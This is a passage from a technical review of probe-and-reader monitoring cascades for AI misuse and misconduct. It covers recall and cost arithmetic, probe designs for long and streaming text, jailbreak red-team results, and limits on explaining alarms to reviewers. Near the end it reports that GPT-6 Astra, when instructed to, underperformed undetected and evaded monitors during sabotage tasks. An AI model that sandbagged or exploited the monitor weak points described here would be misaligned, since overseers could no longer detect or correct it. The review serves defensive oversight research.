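The cascade cuts reading by about 99%. Its recall is the probe's recall times the reader's, 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, because the reader never receives the 20 bad exchanges that the probe missed. The false-positive rates also multiply, leaving only about 100 false alarms.

Real monitors' errors are rarely independent. If both monitors tend to miss the same bad exchanges, the cascade loses less recall and could catch as many as 80. But if the same harmless exchanges, such as security lessons, trigger both, many more than 100 false alarms will remain.

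An operator can recover some recall by lowering the probe's threshold. If flagging 5% of good exchanges raised the probe's recall to 95%, the cascade would catch about 86 bad ones. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an early Anthropic study of such cascades, write the cost as

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_1 + f\,C_2,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of harmless exchanges that reach the second. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the reader and passes on 5% of exchanges, the total is 5.1% of the cost of reading everything.

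The probe's misses are hard to measure. In the first example, 20 bad exchanges remain among the roughly 990,000 that the probe didn't flag. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges would contain 0.2 bad ones on average, so the operator would learn very little about the probe's recall from finding none.

### Recall on unfamiliar conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B. The probes predicted whether a conversation was high-stakes, meaning that the model's output could lead to serious harm, as medical advice can. The researchers trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six datasets that differed from the training data, including medical notes and tool use. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data.

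The average AUROC was above 0.91, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. With this recall in the first stage, the cascade in the example could catch at most 43 of the 100 bad exchanges. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a first filter could run at a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, where recall is much higher. The reader would still have to process at least a fifth of the traffic.

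The probes didn't beat the strongest prompted model when trained only on synthetic data. They overtook it only after McKenzie and colleagues added labelled samples from the datasets the probes would be used on. This fits the failures on unfamiliar data in Ivanova and colleagues' tests. Even 32 samples, half of them high-stakes, helped. But if only 100 in a million exchanges are bad, an operator would have to label about 160,000 random exchanges to find 16 bad ones. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the fine-tuned language models these samples, so the experiment doesn't show that probes benefit more from them than those models would.

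In their cascade, the second stage received the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, and the final score was the average of the two stages' scores. Passing on 40% of conversations gave about the same AUROC as running a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters on all of them. Selecting around the median suits the test data because half of the conversations were high-stakes, which puts the median near the boundary between the classes. In traffic with 100 bad exchanges in a million, the median exchange is harmless and bad ones should score near the top, so the same rule would send the second stage mostly harmless exchanges.

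### From short prompts to very long ones

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google DeepMind trained most of the probes on short prompts because training on long ones took 22 times the resources. The long harmless prompts in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. The long attack prompts placed a harmful request before, after or within similar code.

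Averaging over tokens can hide such a request, just as it can hide a telling sentence in an embedded trace, while taking the highest token score creates 900,000 opportunities for a false alarm. The researchers tested ordinary linear and attention probes and three other designs:

- A moving-average probe, which Cunningham and colleagues introduced, updates a running score with $m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}$, where $s_t$ is the score of token $t$, and keeps the highest value.
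- MultiMax has several scoring directions, called heads. It takes the highest token score for each head and adds them up.
- A rolling attention probe calculates an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

For one head of the rolling probe, if $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its attention weight, the result is

$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}.$$

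The weighted error in the table combines nine error rates, with the most weight on false alarms for ordinary prompts.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, MultiMax in use | 44.0% | 0.0% | 21.93% |
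| Rolling attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 13.4% | 2.21% |

The rolling attention probe, which the researchers selected for further tests, handles long prompts nearly as well as a probe trained on them. It trailed Flash most on attacks that another language model had rewritten as stories, missing 42% of them while Flash missed 21%. It also missed 26% of conversations that become malicious over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash.

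The weighted errors may understate Flash's lead. The paper's formula gives missed attacks a weight of 5, but the published totals match the individual rates only if that weight is 2. With a weight of 5, the error would be about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the rolling probe. One variant of the rolling probe had an error of 2.50%, which is higher than both Flash's and Pro's, although the paper states that this variant outperformed all the language models. Because the uncertainty is large, the safer conclusion is that the best probes came close to these models.

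They did so at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In the cascade, the probe alone decides when its score is very low or very high, and Flash decides the rest. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that the cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending Flash 8% of equally long prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as sending it every prompt, so the lower figure presumably reflects fewer or shorter prompts.

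These experiments informed Google's deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets, not live traffic.

### Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers

Anthropic has published results from real traffic for its classifiers that look for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version increased computation by 23.7%.

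The early study tried to reduce this compute by reusing the guarded model's own computation, either through a probe or through a retrained copy of its last layer that shared all the earlier layers. The task was to detect prompts about biological weapons. The researchers averaged recall over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gave half the weight to rates below 1%. The moving-average probe scored between separate classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded model, and the retrained layer came close to one that used 25%. A cascade with either as its first stage used less than a tenth as much compute as the largest classifier, without a significant loss of performance. Probes can also fail under adversarial pressure, and the second stage of a cascade cannot correct such a failure.

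*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system in which a linear probe reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, that reads both the prompt and the response. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The probe adds almost no computation. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, the researchers estimate that it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

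Paid testers tried to break this system and three earlier ones. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
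| Cascade with a small language model first | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system costs far less, but the evidence that it is more robust is weak. At the previous cascade's rate, testers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding one does not clearly show an improvement. The systems also guarded different models.

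The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored a month of real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of it. At that rate, out of a million exchanges, the probe would send 55,000 to the second stage and the system would refuse about 500. Anthropic describes the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is about a third when compared with the researchers' own version of the older design, which refused 0.073%. The cascade without a probe refused less than the one with it.

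Probes also improve the second stage's verdict. On past jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than a second language model's scores did. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's blocked more attacks than averaging the two language models' scores, although the researchers used the test data to choose the averaging weights.

### Stopping a response midway

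A monitor that scores only finished responses is too late if the user reads the text as the model writes it. A streaming probe scores each token immediately, but it is harder to train because the label covers the whole exchange. Suppose two responses open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the probe's estimate for that paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the loss at each position by

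$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the average score over the last 16 tokens and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A harmless opening has low scores and therefore little weight, so the probe can rate it as harmless without a penalty.

Averaging also suppresses isolated spikes. If one token scores 10 and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1.25, which is below an alarm threshold of zero. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) extends this idea by requiring several parts of the text to support an alarm. Single keywords often trigger probes that use the highest token score. The paper reports a 35.55% improvement in recall over strong streaming probes at a 1% false-positive rate.

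*Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs* (Li and Xue, 2026) describes a probe for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, built using labels from the guard model Qwen3Guard. On Li and Xue's own Chinese dataset, the probe interrupted about 92% of unsafe responses within the first fifth of their tokens. As in Chan and colleagues' early predictions, the probe may partly be detecting harmful requests rather than unsafe responses. *AERIC* (2026) tries to separate the two by comparing a response's hidden states with safe behaviour for the same kind of prompt. It had a higher AUROC than a 4-billion-parameter streaming guard.

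Li and Xue also tested their probe against human labels on 500 safe and 500 unsafe English responses.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, default threshold | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.50 | about 0.1 ms |
| Probe, retuned threshold | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.795 | about 0.1 ms |
| Guard that reads the finished response | – | – | about 0.85 | 450–600 ms |
| Streaming guard | – | – | about 0.85 | 40–54 ms |

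The retuned probe flagged about 99 of the 500 safe responses, or 20%. This false-positive rate should be lower on ordinary traffic, but a probe that interrupts users on its own needs a rate far below 20%. Li and Xue let the probe make the final decision in their main experiments, but they also recommend a cascade in which a full guard checks the responses the probe flags. The probe can check every second token with almost no loss of F1. If it checks only every hundredth token, recall falls to between 0.19 and 0.27 because it skips short unsafe passages.

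*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a streaming probe with about 2 million parameters that scores the user's intent, the safety of the response and the risk of hallucination. The probe adds less than 0.5% overhead to running the model. The paper also introduces a benchmark for alert timing, which overall F1 doesn't measure. It tests whether a monitor raises no alert during a harmless opening and raises one when unsafe content begins.

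### Misuse and a model's own misconduct

Most of this deployment evidence concerns misuse, where a user asks for something dangerous. Developers can generate thousands of such requests from written rules and have a language model label them. The high-stakes probes were trained on labels from GPT-4o, Li and Xue's on labels from Qwen3Guard, and the probe in Anthropic's main experiments on labels from a fine-tuned Claude model. These probes largely imitate language models that read the text, using much less compute.

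Training a probe on a text reader's labels works when the danger is visible in the text. If a model conceals misconduct, the text reader will label the bad example as good, and the probe will learn the same mistake. The developer then needs labels from another source, such as the hidden tests that exposed cheating in Jiang and colleagues' coding experiments.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra makes this problem more pressing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on September 3, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes escaped the monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new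 Astra model* quotes the model card, which describes the decrease in monitorability as substantial and reports it at most output lengths.

OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought, although it found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary text, and most of the findings come from tests in which the model was told to evade monitors. This conclusion is a reason to test compact signals, but the overview doesn't name hidden states as the alternative and gives no evidence that compact signals work.

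OpenAI monitors for misaligned behaviour in all external use of Astra that involves tools, and this monitoring takes significant compute. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as evidence of better alignment, and its other evaluations point the same way. But a monitor that relies on the chain of thought would also raise fewer flags if the model wrote less incriminating text, so the lower count alone doesn't show that Astra is better aligned.

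A probe at the front of a cascade doesn't solve this if a text reader makes the final decision, because the reader may clear a flagged exchange whose trace looks innocent. Combining the two scores, as Anthropic does, lets a strong signal from the hidden states outweigh the text, but then the text may not explain the alarm.

### Alarms without a readable reason

A monitor that reads the full trace can quote the sentence that caused an alarm, and a human reviewer can check that sentence in seconds. A probe gives only a number, so the reviewer has to read the exchange and guess what caused the alarm. In the million-exchange example, at five minutes per alarm, reviewing the probe's 10,079 alarms would take about 840 hours, and reviewing the cascade's 172 would take about 14 hours.

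A reviewer who isn't told why a conversation was flagged may also miss a systematic mistake. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' tests, a user asked whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through the emergency exit doors. The probe classified this as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". A reviewer who saw only the score could dismiss the alarm but wouldn't know which other conversations the same word might affect. An operator would also struggle to explain a refusal to a user who appealed it.

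An attention probe can partly explain its score, which combines how high-stakes each token looks with how much weight that token gets. In one example, "money" and "launder" were high on both. In another, "jammer" looked high-stakes, but "research" and "purposes" got more weight, and the probe classified the request as low-stakes. These values show which tokens produced the score, but they may not show what in the text caused it, because each token's hidden state also reflects the text before it.

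A second stage helps the reviewer only if it gives a reason that matches the final decision. Suppose a system uses Anthropic's weights and raises an alarm when the combined score is above zero. If the probe's score is 4 and the classifier's is −2, the combined score is 1.3, so the system raises an alarm even though the classifier alone would have cleared the exchange. A language model could write an explanation afterwards, but as with guards that reason in vectors, the explanation might sound plausible without reflecting what caused the decision.

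Hidden states are most valuable when the text looks innocent, but then a reviewer can't confirm an alarm by reading the text. If reviewers dismiss every such alarm, the system will catch little more than a text monitor would, and if they uphold every one, they can't correct the probe's mistakes. They could compare an agent's account with the files it changed, or rerun the exchange without a suspected hint. But these checks take time, and the reviewer first needs some idea of what went wrong, which a readable reason would have provided.
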